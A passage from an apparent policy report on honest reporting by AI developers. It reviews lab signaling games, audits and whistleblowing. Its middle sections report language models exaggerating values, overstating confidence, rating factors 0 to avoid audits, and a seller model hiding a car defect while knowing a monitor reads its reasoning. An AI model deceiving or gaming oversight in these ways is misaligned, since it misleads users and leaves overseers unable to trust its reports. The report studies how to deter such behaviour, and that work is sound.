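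Suppose half the senders with a 3 say "5", and everyone with a 5 tells the truth. A receiver hears "5" and then gets a signal of 3. If the signal for a 3 or a 5 is wrong 20% of the time, there is a 20% chance that the sender was honest. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the chance is 5%.

The mild penalty took 18 points from the sender and the strong one took 54. A successful exaggeration could gain 53 points, so even the strong penalty would have deterred a selfish sender only if receivers punished nearly every time. The harshest penalty took the sender's earnings from all 30 rounds unless the sender correctly guessed the roll of a die. It deterred lying when the signal was wrong 5% of the time but not when it was wrong 20%.

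Receivers punished less often as the penalties became harsher. The paper concludes that people worry more about punishing an innocent sender harshly than about letting a liar off lightly. Receivers may also have wanted to keep their own points, since they had to give up 4, 12 or 300 points to punish, depending on the penalty.

As in Behnk's experiment, receivers followed messages more closely when they could punish senders, even though senders did not necessarily exaggerate less. The rounds with punishment always came second, so experience may explain some of this change. At the end, 71% of players said they would rather play without punishment, mainly because players preferred whichever game had earned them more.

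### Checking one claim out of two

A regulator can rarely check every claim in a system card. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein worked out in 2004 and 2006 how a receiver should use a single check. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) tested that theory on 192 students in Nottingham.

The sender gets two cards, each with a value from 1 to 9. The hand is good if the values add up to at least 11, as they do in 36 of the 81 possible hands. The sender claims a value for each card, and the receiver sees one of the cards before accepting or rejecting the hand. The receiver earns a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one, while the sender earns a point whenever the receiver accepts. In one version the receiver chose which card to see, and in the other the sender chose. Students kept their roles for 30 rounds but changed partners,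 and each point was worth £0.50.

Suppose the receiver checks one of the two cards at random, and accepts if the claim about that card is true and the claimed total is at least 11. A sender with a 9 and a 1 can then claim a 9 and a 5 and be accepted half the time. Lying about one card works equally often for every bad hand except two 1s, so against senders who do this the receiver misjudges 22 of the 81 hands on average, or 27%.

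Glazer and Rubinstein found a better rule. The receiver checks the higher claim and accepts only if it is true and the card is at least a 7. The receiver wrongly accepts 12 bad hands, such as a 9 and a 1, and wrongly rejects three good ones, such as two 6s. That is an error on 15 of 81 hands, or 18.5%, and no other rule does better against a sender who makes the best reply to it. In theory, the receiver can do equally well if the sender chooses which card to show, because the sender will show the higher card and the receiver can again accept only a 7 or above. The theory doesn't guarantee that players will settle on this outcome, because the game has many other equilibria in which the receiver does worse.

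Only 3 of the 96 students who acted as senders never lied. In both versions, senders gave both card values truthfully for fewer than 20% of their bad hands. When senders could choose which card to show, they showed the higher one for 96% of their claims of a good hand. That card contradicted the claim in fewer than 4% of cases, because senders who lied nearly always did so about the hidden card. When receivers chose, they checked the card with the higher claimed value only 65% of the time, but they caught a false claim in 30% of cases.

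Despite this large difference in detection, receivers were about equally accurate. They misjudged 23% of hands when the sender chose the card and 22% when they chose it themselves, and they accepted 28% of bad hands in both versions. Receivers generally required a higher card when the sender had picked it, as they should. Who chose the card mainly affected which bad hands receivers accepted. They accepted 68% of bad hands with at least one card of 7 or above when the sender chose, and 44% when the receiver did. For bad hands without such a card, the rates were 14% and 23%.

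In the 2018 version of the paper, the researchers had expected receivers to do better when senders chose, because showing the best card is an obvious strategy and the right response is fairly simple. The published paper (2023) includes a third version of the game with no check, which confirms that seeing some evidence helped receivers.

Receivers could have used the evidence better. Against these students, who did not always lie cleverly, Glazer and Rubinstein's rule would have misjudged about 15% of hands when the receiver chose which card to check and 18% when the sender chose, provided the receiver also rejected any hand that the sender admitted was bad. That is within 1% of the highest score any strategy could have earned. Choosing the card could therefore have helped receivers, but they wasted the advantage by checking the lower claim too often and accepting too many low cards.

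A clean result on a test that the developer picked is weak evidence that the rest of the system card is honest. An AI regulator can still learn from it by assuming that it is the developer's best result. How strict to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and the experiment treated them as equally bad. If senders always show their higher card, the probability that the hand is good is 88% when that card is a 9, 73% when it is an 8 and 54% when it is a 7. The regulator in the earlier worked example needed to be 80% sure, so it should accept only a 9, and would reject 21 of the 36 good hands.

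Receivers in Nottingham also knew there were exactly two cards, but a regulator may not know how many tests the developer chose its best result from.

### From students to companies

The participants in Castellón and Nottingham were students playing for at most a few euros or pounds a round, but even at that scale the stakes affected their honesty. In Behnk's experiment, with a 10% chance of detection, honesty fell from 67% to 27% when the possible gain rose from €1 to €10 and the harm stayed the same. The penalty also fell from three times the gain to less than a third of it, so the drop in honesty could reflect the higher stakes, the relatively weaker penalty, or both. AI developers face both high stakes and relatively weak penalties, since the fines under SB 53 are small compared with the value of a leading model. A fine also lets the developer keep the profits from releasing the model,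 whereas Behnk's penalty took back the liar's gain.

Each sender played only once, which probably made the penalty look more effective than it would be over time. Senders had no chance to learn that receivers used it only about half the time, but a company that deals with the same regulator for years would learn how often it imposes penalties. But a company also has a reputation to lose, unlike Behnk's anonymous senders, so repeated dealings could make it either more or less honest.

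It is also unclear whether the fear of punishment that may have kept some students honest would affect companies in the same way. The employees who write a system card may feel it, particularly if they could lose their jobs, but a company can spread the decision over many people and have lawyers estimate the odds of punishment. The company would then behave more like the selfish sender in the theory, who lies whenever he benefits from lying.

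Behnk's experiment also had no third-party reporter. A computer decided whether a lie was revealed, so nobody had to look for lies and the sender had nobody to bribe. Behnk and colleagues cite a model in which punishment can deter less once an authority delegates monitoring to someone with their own interests. In a laboratory test closer to AI auditing, a paid third party would decide how often to check and could profit from silence or false accusations, and the same sender would play several rounds.

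## Experiments with language models as senders

Experiments with people are expensive, and many of those above had only about 30 senders for each rule. Researchers can instead give a language model private information and a sender's payoffs, and collect thousands of messages. This lets them compare many reporting rules at low cost and test whether the model reports truthfully when its instructions reward it for doing otherwise. It doesn't test how companies behave, including the company that built the model.

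### Exaggeration that a receiver can undo

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) had eight models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. On the earlier scale of 0 to 100, the sender did best if the receiver acted on a figure up to 12 points above the true value. Four of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and the other four were non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

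The study collected 39,569 messages and scored how much they revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The averages below leave out Llama 3.3, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Conflict of interest | Most ranges in theory | Highest score in theory | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 point | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 4 points | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
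| 8 points | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 12 points | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models' messages revealed far more information than the theory allows, but most were false. The models typically stated the true value plus the conflict of interest. With a 1-point conflict, 99.5% of messages were within 0.2 points of that sum. A receiver who knows this can subtract the extra point and learn the truth. A receiver who takes the message at face value does exactly what suits the sender. The models behaved much like the developer in the earlier example who says 50 when the truth is 60. Telling them to maximize their payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

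The receiver in this experiment was a statistical program, called a decoder, that had learned from other messages how to correct for the exaggeration. With this receiver, vagueness would have hurt the sender. In a 12-point conflict, the sender's loss is 144 (the square of 12) if it reveals everything, but averages 496 if it uses the two-range message from the theory. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results don't show what the models would do if vagueness benefited them.

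The choice of decoder could also have reversed the findings. One decoder compared messages by their general meaning and could not read the value of a number, so it scored almost fully revealing messages as nearly empty. The planned decoder used the first number in each message. It failed when the researchers told the models how many ranges the theory predicts, because some messages then said "Interval 7" while others gave the ends of a range, such as 0.51 and 0.74, and the decoder treated 7 and 0.51 as values on the same scale. With a 1-point conflict, GPT-5.5 stated the theoretical ranges exactly in 80% of its messages, but this decoder scored it 0.17, and a corrected one scored it 0.54. The researchers confirmed the correction by checking the ranges in the raw text. The same check would be sensible for anyone who uses software to score developers' documents.

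With that hint, the reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the conflict. The other models almost never did, and no model used the ranges without the hint.

Models are not always this revealing. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine models publicly announced a move in a game and then chose one. The study scored 20,428 cases in which the move differed from the announcement. Both studies included Claude Sonnet 4.5.

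### Overstated confidence

Exaggeration can do more damage when the sender has only a few words to choose from, because the receiver can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that reports high or low confidence in its ability to do a task. A user then either pays the agent to try or does the work herself. If she does it herself, she never learns whether the agent would have succeeded.

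In the two-round model, honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user assumed that every report was honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so falsely claiming high confidence would not hurt the agent's reputation. A similar problem could arise with AI developers, since an accident does less to expose a false safety claim if the public already trusts the developer.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success, so it could not misreport by misjudging its own ability. They tested 100 combinations of the user's beliefs about the agent and the weight on the immediate fee. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, which it would probably fail, and on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete. In the cases where the theory predicts that a strategic agent always claims high confidence, the model did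 so on 72% of the hard tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to the model underestimating how often the user would accept a high-confidence report. It estimated about 68% when she would always have accepted.

The incentive also distorted the model's reports of how likely it was to be right on real multiple-choice maths questions. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and 19 points inside it. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

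To estimate the harm to users, the researchers simulated a user who received reports that followed the model's habits. A user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. One who knew exactly how often the model bluffed could avoid only 29% of that loss, because she could no longer tell from "high confidence" which tasks were hard. Warning regulators that developers exaggerate would similarly do little to help them tell safe systems from unsafe ones.

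### Checking what the sender admits

When a regulator can't check everything, starting with the hazards that the developer itself calls serious can backfire. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using a set-up in which a model answers a question and rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question (each "factor") influenced its answer. A verifier then changes some of the factors, one at a time, and records how often the answer changes. For each factor checked, the model loses the square of the difference between its rating and the measured influence, and it loses nothing on unchecked factors.

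Suppose there are two factors, each of which changes the answer half the time, and the verifier can check one of them with three trials. A truthful rating of 0.5 still loses 0.25/3, or about 0.083, on average, because three trials give only a rough measurement. A rating of 0 loses another 0.25, for a total of 0.333, if the verifier checks it. But if the verifier checks factors in proportion to their ratings, a model that rates everything 0 is never checked.

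| How the verifier chooses | Expected loss from truthful ratings | Expected loss from rating both 0 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 0.083 | 0 |
| At random | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| At random 10% of the time, otherwise by ratings | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| At random 50% of the time, otherwise by ratings | 0.083 | 0.167 |

Hiding everything is the better choice under the first rule, and telling the truth is better under the second. In this example, a mixed rule also makes telling the truth the better choice if the verifier chooses at random more than 25% of the time.

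The incentive to hide comes from noise in the audits. In the paper's example, a question about hiring, each factor either always or never changes the answer. An accurate report would therefore lose nothing under an audit, so hiding the factors would be no better than telling the truth. Similarly, a developer has less reason to hide a hazard if it trusts the auditor to measure it correctly.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the best ratings for a simulated agent in 4,000 cases. The agent hid 37% of the factors when audits followed its ratings and none when audits were random. Choosing 10% of audits at random was enough to make about 98% of ratings truthful, probably because most factors in these cases had clear effects. When the agent received a bonus for each reported factor that the verifier checked, it exaggerated 63% of the factors.

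Language models followed the incentives closely only when the researchers stated the expected rewards. Five Qwen and DeepSeek models chose from a list of possible reports. When the list showed the expected reward for each report, they nearly always hid everything under the first rule and told the truth under random audits. But the researchers also told them to pick the highest reward shown, so this mainly tested whether they could find the largest number. When they had to work out the rewards from a description of the audit rule, they adapted much less, even though they were told that factors rated 0 would almost never be checked. In repeated games with feedback, the models hid more under the first rule, as the theory predicts.

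Random checks can also catch mistakes that nobody had an incentive to make. One question described a woman who did badly in the maths part of a job interview and a man who did well, and asked who was good at maths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the man. Its answer changed when the verifier changed the candidates' identities, even though it had given identity a rating of 0. The model's instructions for that report offered no reward for hiding anything. A verifier that used the ratings to decide what to check would not have tested identity.

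Audits can still depend on what the sender reports, as the benefits agency's audits did in the earlier theory. The danger is that a sender could make an audit less likely by reporting falsely. An AI regulator could avoid this by auditing some of the hazards that a developer calls minor in its system card or leaves out.

### Random audits of specific claims

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested random audits in a simulated trading firm where GPT-4.1 played both a trader and a risk manager. The trader proposed a trade, either alone or with a short explanation and up to four checkable claims (for example, that the risk was within the firm's limit). The manager audited some proposals at random and decided which to approve. Each setting ran for 1,000 proposals.

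When the trader made checkable claims, the manager approved more than 96% of the trades that were just within the limits. Without claims, it approved about 9% of them when there were no audits and none when it audited every proposal. The experiment's rules largely guaranteed this difference, because the manager had instructions to reject borderline proposals that came without claims.

The audits seem to have done little to keep the trader honest. Even with no audits, fewer than 1% of the trades the manager approved broke the limits. In another test, the trader gained 2 from getting a bad trade approved and lost 1 if an audit exposed it. By the earlier deterrence condition, the trader gains on average from lying unless the manager catches at least two-thirds of its lies, but the manager audited only 30% of proposals. Yet only 0.4% of approved trades were bad. The model's training or its prompt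 probably explains this better than the threat of an audit.

Bańka and Chudziak also found that checking one random claim per audit kept bad approvals about as rare as checking all four, which they attribute to deterrence. But the trader never failed a single-claim audit, while it failed 26% of the four-claim audits, so the single-claim audits posed little threat to it. The experiment can't show that a quick check of one claim would deter a sender that was willing to lie.

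### Models that flag other models

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) added a third party to a used-car sale. The seller knew, but the buyer did not, that the car's transmission was failing and that a replacement could cost about $6,000, nearly half the asking price of $12,600. A small monitoring model read the seller's private reasoning along with its messages and warned the buyer whenever it detected concealment.

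With the monitor, buyers walked away more often, but weaker buyer models often accepted bad deals even after a warning. In 100 further sales, the researchers told the seller that a monitor might be reading its reasoning. The seller changed its behaviour but kept concealing the defect.

This is weak evidence about whether flags deter voluntary lies, because the researchers instructed the seller to hide the defect and the seller faced no penalty for being flagged. The monitor also had better access than most outside evaluators of AI developers, who can't read a company's internal discussions as they happen. The result for weak buyers is more widely relevant, since even a correct flag does little to help a receiver who doesn't know how to respond to it.

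*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reporting system that also penalizes false flags. An agent does a task, a monitor reads the full record and either flags deception or gives the all-clear, and a separate verifier judges the monitor's claim. The monitor's reward is c for exposing real deception, zero for a correct all-clear, and −c for a false flag or a missed deception. The agent receives a penalty when the verifier upholds a flag.

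If the verifier is always right, a monitor that maximizes this score flags whenever it estimates the probability of deception at above one-third, because at one-third a flag and an all-clear both have an expected score of −c/3. Many flags could therefore be false, so honest agents depend on the verifier to reject them. Li and colleagues prove that every equilibrium is honest if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from deception and the verifier's average errors are smaller than c/2. With larger errors, a false flag could score better than a correct all-clear.

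The researchers trained small Gemma and Qwen models in this way, adjusting both the agent and the monitor according to their scores. In role-playing tasks, the method outperformed the strongest alternative by 26.0% on a measure of reduced deception. In online shopping tasks, it raised success without deception by 39.8%. The gains persisted when the monitor was weaker than the agent.

This is the closest of these experiments to third-party reporting with a penalty, and it suggests that such a system can make a language model more honest. But it compares whole training methods, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from penalizing the agent and how much from penalizing false flags. The monitor also read every record without any burden to itself, and nobody could bribe it or retaliate against it.

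### From models to companies

The arithmetic of the audit rule should apply to AI developers because it doesn't depend on who the sender is. Any sender that wants to minimize its expected loss has a reason to disclose less if disclosure attracts checks and silence doesn't. Even if they find nothing wrong, real audits take up staff time and may delay a release, so a developer's incentive to stay silent may be stronger than in the example.

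The lying rates don't carry over to developers in the same way. They depend on the prompt's wording and the model's training, and *Four Bridges* (2026) notes that further training on honest answers can reduce deception. GPT-4.1's good behaviour without audits may reflect training of this kind, which a company's managers have not had. The 56% rate of false confidence is also a poor estimate of how often a developer would overstate a model's safety.

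Models may also have read the theory an experiment is meant to test. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 an impossible number of ranges, it usually accepted the number and stated a correct range in at most 2% of messages. It may therefore have succeeded earlier by recalling a published formula rather than by working out what was in its interest.

Li and colleagues trained a model under a reporting rule, which is a better analogy for a company that learns from what its regulator punishes. But a model in training can try a task many times, while a developer makes only a few major releases a year and has lawyers who can study the rule in advance. Experiments with models are probably most useful for finding loopholes, such as rating every factor 0, before regulators try a rule on companies.

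## Field evidence from taxes, pollution audits and whistleblowing

Governments have applied reporting rules to companies and taxpayers for decades. In Denmark and in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers could compare what people reported with the truth in randomly chosen cases, including ones nobody had complained about. Researchers who study whistleblowing can't do this, because they see only the frauds that someone has exposed.

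### Income that someone else reports

Danish employers and banks tell the tax authority what they have paid people. Taxpayers themselves report other income, such as earnings from self-employment. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of over 40,000 taxpayers. Inspectors thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, the tax authority sent randomly chosen people in both halves letters threatening an audit.

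According to an earlier version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, people hid 0.3% of the income that third parties reported and 37% of the income they were left to report themselves. The published version raised the second figure to 41.6%. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so people hid only about 2% overall, most of it from the remaining 5%.

Inspectors chose the taxpayers at random, but third-party reporting was not randomly assigned, and people who work for themselves may also be more willing to cheat. The letters help to separate the two explanations. Like the earlier audits, they led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties reported, which makes sense if people were already declaring nearly all of that income. The 37% may be too low, since even a thorough inspector can miss cash payments that left no record.

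The deterrence condition explains why third-party reports work so well. Suppose a taxpayer would save 40 in tax by hiding some income. If the tax authority catches half of such lies, the penalty has to be at least 40 to deter them. If employers' reports let it catch 99% of them, a penalty of about 0.4 is enough.

Employers also avoid most of the problems that theory predicts for self-interested reporters. An employer needs payroll records to run its business, so reporting wages takes little extra work. It normally deducts wages from its taxable profit, so understating them would raise its own tax bill. And because it reports everyone's wages, it isn't accusing anyone, so employees have no particular reason to retaliate.

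Third-party reporting fails if the employer gains from misreporting too, for instance by paying part of a wage in cash and splitting the tax saved with the worker. A large company would find this harder to hide than a small one, because it has more employees who could reveal it.

The closest equivalent in AI might be a cloud company that rents computers to a developer. It measures usage for billing, so it could tell a regulator how much computing power the developer had used without judging whether a model was safe. But some cloud companies have invested in the developers they serve, which gives them a stake that a Danish employer lacks. Cloud companies also don't routinely measure how dangerous a customer's model is, so a developer could report its computing power accurately and still mislead the regulator about hazards, much as Danish taxpayers were honest about wages and hid other income.

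### Auditors whom the polluter pays

Since 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. For many of them, a private auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the state regulator. Under the written rules, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

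But plants chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors apparently reported measurements they hadn't taken.

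Duflo and colleagues tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly selected about half the plants, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings at these plants, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

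Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the ordinary system. The shares of readings within the legal limits, calculated from the paper's regression estimates, were as follows:

| System | According to auditors | According to the colleges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If auditors never reported a clean reading as too high, about 66% of the readings they called compliant were truly compliant under the ordinary system, and 92% were under the reformed one. Only the second figure meets the 80% certainty that the regulator in the earlier worked example needed before acting.

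The false readings also clustered just below the limit. For airborne particles, auditors under the ordinary system put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. A reading just below the limit shows compliance and is less likely to attract attention than a very low one. An AI regulator could look for similar clusters of scores just below a danger threshold without access to any model. It would need many comparable scores, though, and a few developers with a few releases a year might not produce enough.

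The audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed system than at their other clients, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Certifying AI evaluators for skill and integrity, but letting developers pick among them, would not fix this problem.

### What the plants did in response

Average pollution at plants under the reformed system fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) compared with the other plants. Most of the drop came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

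The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and many of them remained over the limit. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to gain from cleaning up. A few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary system also increased the estimated overall reduction. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

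Plants had reason to care what auditors found because the regulator punished violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cited about a quarter of the plants and cut off water or electricity at least once to about 10%. Honest reports would probably have had less effect if the regulator had rarely acted.

The experiment measured the auditors' honesty more directly than the plants'. In Gujarat, the audit made up much of what a plant told the regulator, so more honest auditing made the plant's account more truthful. AI developers, by contrast, write their own system cards, and an honest audit published alongside a card could correct readers' beliefs even if the card stayed the same.

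The reform also did not significantly change the share of plants that submitted no audit, which was between 26% and 36% in each group every year. Some of these plants claimed they were exempt, and others had closed or changed their products. A regulator of AI developers would have the same problem if a company could avoid an audit by arguing that its model fell outside the rules.

Unlike the colleges' visits, which were unannounced, the auditors' visits were known to plants in advance. Plants could therefore run their pollution controls harder on the day of an audit, much as an AI developer could submit a more careful version of its model for testing.

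### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the reformed system had a randomly assigned auditor who was paid centrally and whose readings might be repeated. In the second year, all of these auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. Duflo and colleagues therefore can't say how much each part of the reform contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone.

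If plants could still choose their auditors, repeated readings would help less, because auditors would still win business by being known as lenient. If auditors were paid more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the money and invent the numbers as before. Random assignment would also fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

There are some hints about the effects of individual parts of the reform. The pollution that auditors reported at plants in the reformed system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay. But the new pay rule started everywhere in the reformed system at once, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that audit firms became more accurate at plants under the ordinary system after the colleges had repeated one of the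 firms' readings there, possibly because the firms realized that those plants could be checked too.

Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The same audit firms kept reporting less truthfully at plants outside the reform, even though they could have spent the extra income on better work there. Duflo and colleagues also estimate that taking the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the reform paid about 21,000 more, so an honest auditor was no better off on average than one who had made up the readings.

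Evidence from credit ratings suggests that who chooses and pays the rater matters in itself. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. The comparison was not an experiment, but it is consistent with the result in Gujarat.

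Governments have mostly not changed these incentives. In 2002, after accounting scandals in the United States, three former heads of the country's financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Gujarat already had a similar rule, but false reports were still common, perhaps because a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another.

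AI regulators who want a similar result would be safest copying the experiment's whole package. Paying evaluators from a common fund, for example, might achieve little if developers still chose the evaluators and nobody repeated the tests.

### What moves whistleblowers

An auditor on a scheduled visit sees what the client shows it, but an employee may also see what happens on other days. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators detected much of the fraud. According to the 2007 version of the paper, employees revealed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, auditors and the media 14% each, and the SEC 6%. Concern for reputation seemed to be a weak motive for revealing fraud, except for journalists covering large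 cases.

For their proposal for an AI whistleblower office, Beri and Baker compiled detailed histories of 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, with cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% were insiders, mostly mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% seem to have had moral reasons for reporting, though often alongside other reasons. At least a third had a grudge, but that doesn't mean their reports were false, since wrongdoing can itself cause a grudge and all the cases in the sample were successful.

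Money played a part for 27% of the 30 whistleblowers. This is little evidence of how well rewards work, because only four of them used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker found just one case in which a reward might have been the only motive. In that case, Harry Markopolos reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

In at least 40% of cases, whistleblowers had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on their report. Fear of retaliation (43%) and social pressure (47%) were about equally common deterrents. The true figures could be much higher, since many case histories were unclear on these points.

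Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organization, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. Between 20% and 33% had taken part in the wrongdoing. Liars in Reuben and Stephenson's experiment rarely reported others, but a real employee may expect lenient treatment for coming forward.

Whistleblowers sometimes acted too late to prevent harm. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. But among cases of continuous wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time, so a report might arrive after the company had replaced the model it described.

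### Who reads the tips

A whistleblower office also needs enough staff to find the useful reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people, fewer than one for every 500 tips. However, awards often relate to tips from earlier years, and a tip can be useful without earning an award.

Beri and Baker cite criticism that only 30 to 50 employees sift these tips. Each employee would then handle roughly 500 to 830 tips a year, or at least two every working day. Tips about an AI system might take longer, because an investigator may have to rerun a test or understand how engineers trained the model.

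Handling reports slowly weakens employees' incentive to file them. If true reports rarely lead to a penalty, employees expect less reward and have more reason to believe that nobody will act.

Making reports harder to file can limit weak ones. The False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, lets private citizens sue a company on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. A whistleblower has to prepare a lawsuit and may get nothing, so someone with weak evidence has more reason not to sue than someone with good evidence. But an employee with good evidence and little money may also decide not to sue.

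Under the Act, companies can also owe three times the government's loss, plus a fine for each false claim. If a company gained exactly what the government lost, paying triple would leave it worse off by twice its gain, before the fines. In the earlier notation, L would be 2V, and a company would do at least as well by being honest if at least a third of lies led to a full penalty.

### What larger rewards changed

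The best quantitative evidence on rewards comes from lawsuits under this Act. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studies more than 5,000 of them, filed between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals-court decisions in that period increased what whistleblowers could expect to earn in some parts of the country. The paper compares the courts bound by each decision with courts elsewhere, before and after the ruling.

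Courts where rewards rose received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Department of Justice spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit. The share of suits it joined rose by about 3%, as did the share that ended in a settlement. If the larger rewards had mainly attracted worthless claims, these shares should have fallen. The longer investigations are weaker evidence that the claims had merit, because confusing cases can also take a long time. A settlement doesn't prove wrongdoing, since a company may settle to avoid the expense of a trial.

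Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who had first complained internally, despite some companies' worry that rewards will lead employees to go straight to the authorities. In their 2007 paper, Dyck and colleagues also found that rewards in cases of fraud against the government helped detection without increasing frivolous suits.

Whistleblowers suffered for reporting, but perhaps less than earlier studies implied. Employees reported no retaliation in only 21% of the cases, and more than a third said they had lost their jobs. These accounts come from their own lawsuits, so they may be one-sided. To measure the longer-term effect on income, Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same gender, similar age and similar position. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' estimated incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower, a difference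 of $5,500 to $6,500 a year.

The expected reward was about $140,000, which would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years. But that reward is an average, and someone whose case fails receives nothing. The income figures are also estimates based on the median income of each person's neighbourhood, so they would miss the loss of someone who earned less but didn't move.

A reward of this size might persuade fewer people at a leading AI developer. Beri and Baker suggest paying whistleblowers a larger share of the penalty than the SEC's 10% to 30%, unless penalties are high enough to compensate AI employees for risking their careers. Under SB 53, 30% of the maximum penalty would be only $300,000 per violation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has claimed that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few employees get offers like that, but some would lose a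 great deal of money if whistleblowing ended their career in the industry.

### The frauds nobody reports

All these whistleblowing studies begin with cases that came to light. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 19% of the frauds that were exposed. If only half of frauds came to light, employees would have revealed fewer than one in ten of all frauds.

The same problem makes it hard to tell whether rewards deter fraud. Suppose companies commit 100 frauds a year and whistleblowers report 30% of them, which produces 30 lawsuits. A larger reward might raise the reporting rate to 40% and reduce the number of frauds to 80, which would produce 32 lawsuits. It might instead raise the reporting rate to 32% and deter nobody, which would also produce 32. Lawsuits rise by about 7% either way, close to what Dey and colleagues found, but companies commit less fraud only in the first case.

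Missing cases also distort the picture of how companies respond. The employees in Dey and colleagues' data said that their companies had mostly ignored the problem and had opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases. Companies that listened and fixed a problem would have given employees less reason to sue, so they are probably missing from the data. Beri and Baker's sample similarly contains no failed whistleblowers. They tried to make up for this by noting what colleagues who stayed silent had faced, but the public record contains little about those colleagues.

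Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee that addresses deterrence more directly. Lee compared two groups of companies, one of which was subject to state laws that let citizens sue and receive a share of the recovery, and concluded that such laws can help deter fraud. But states don't adopt these laws at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Researchers also need a sign of fraud that doesn't depend on whistleblowers, or they face the same ambiguity as with the lawsuits.

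Denmark and Gujarat avoided much of this problem by checking at random. An AI regulator could likewise have someone retest a random sample of safety claims, whether or not anyone had complained. The share that failed would give an estimate of how many claims were false. Counting complaints can't provide this estimate, because a year without complaints may mean either that developers were honest or that nobody dared to speak.

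### When there is no agreed measure

The random checks in Denmark and Gujarat worked because people broadly agreed on what to measure. Both the employer and the employee can record a wage. In Gujarat, the legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the colleges doing the checks used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, at the same points in the plant. Pollution varies from day to day, but a large and consistent gap between the two sets of readings was good evidence of false reporting.

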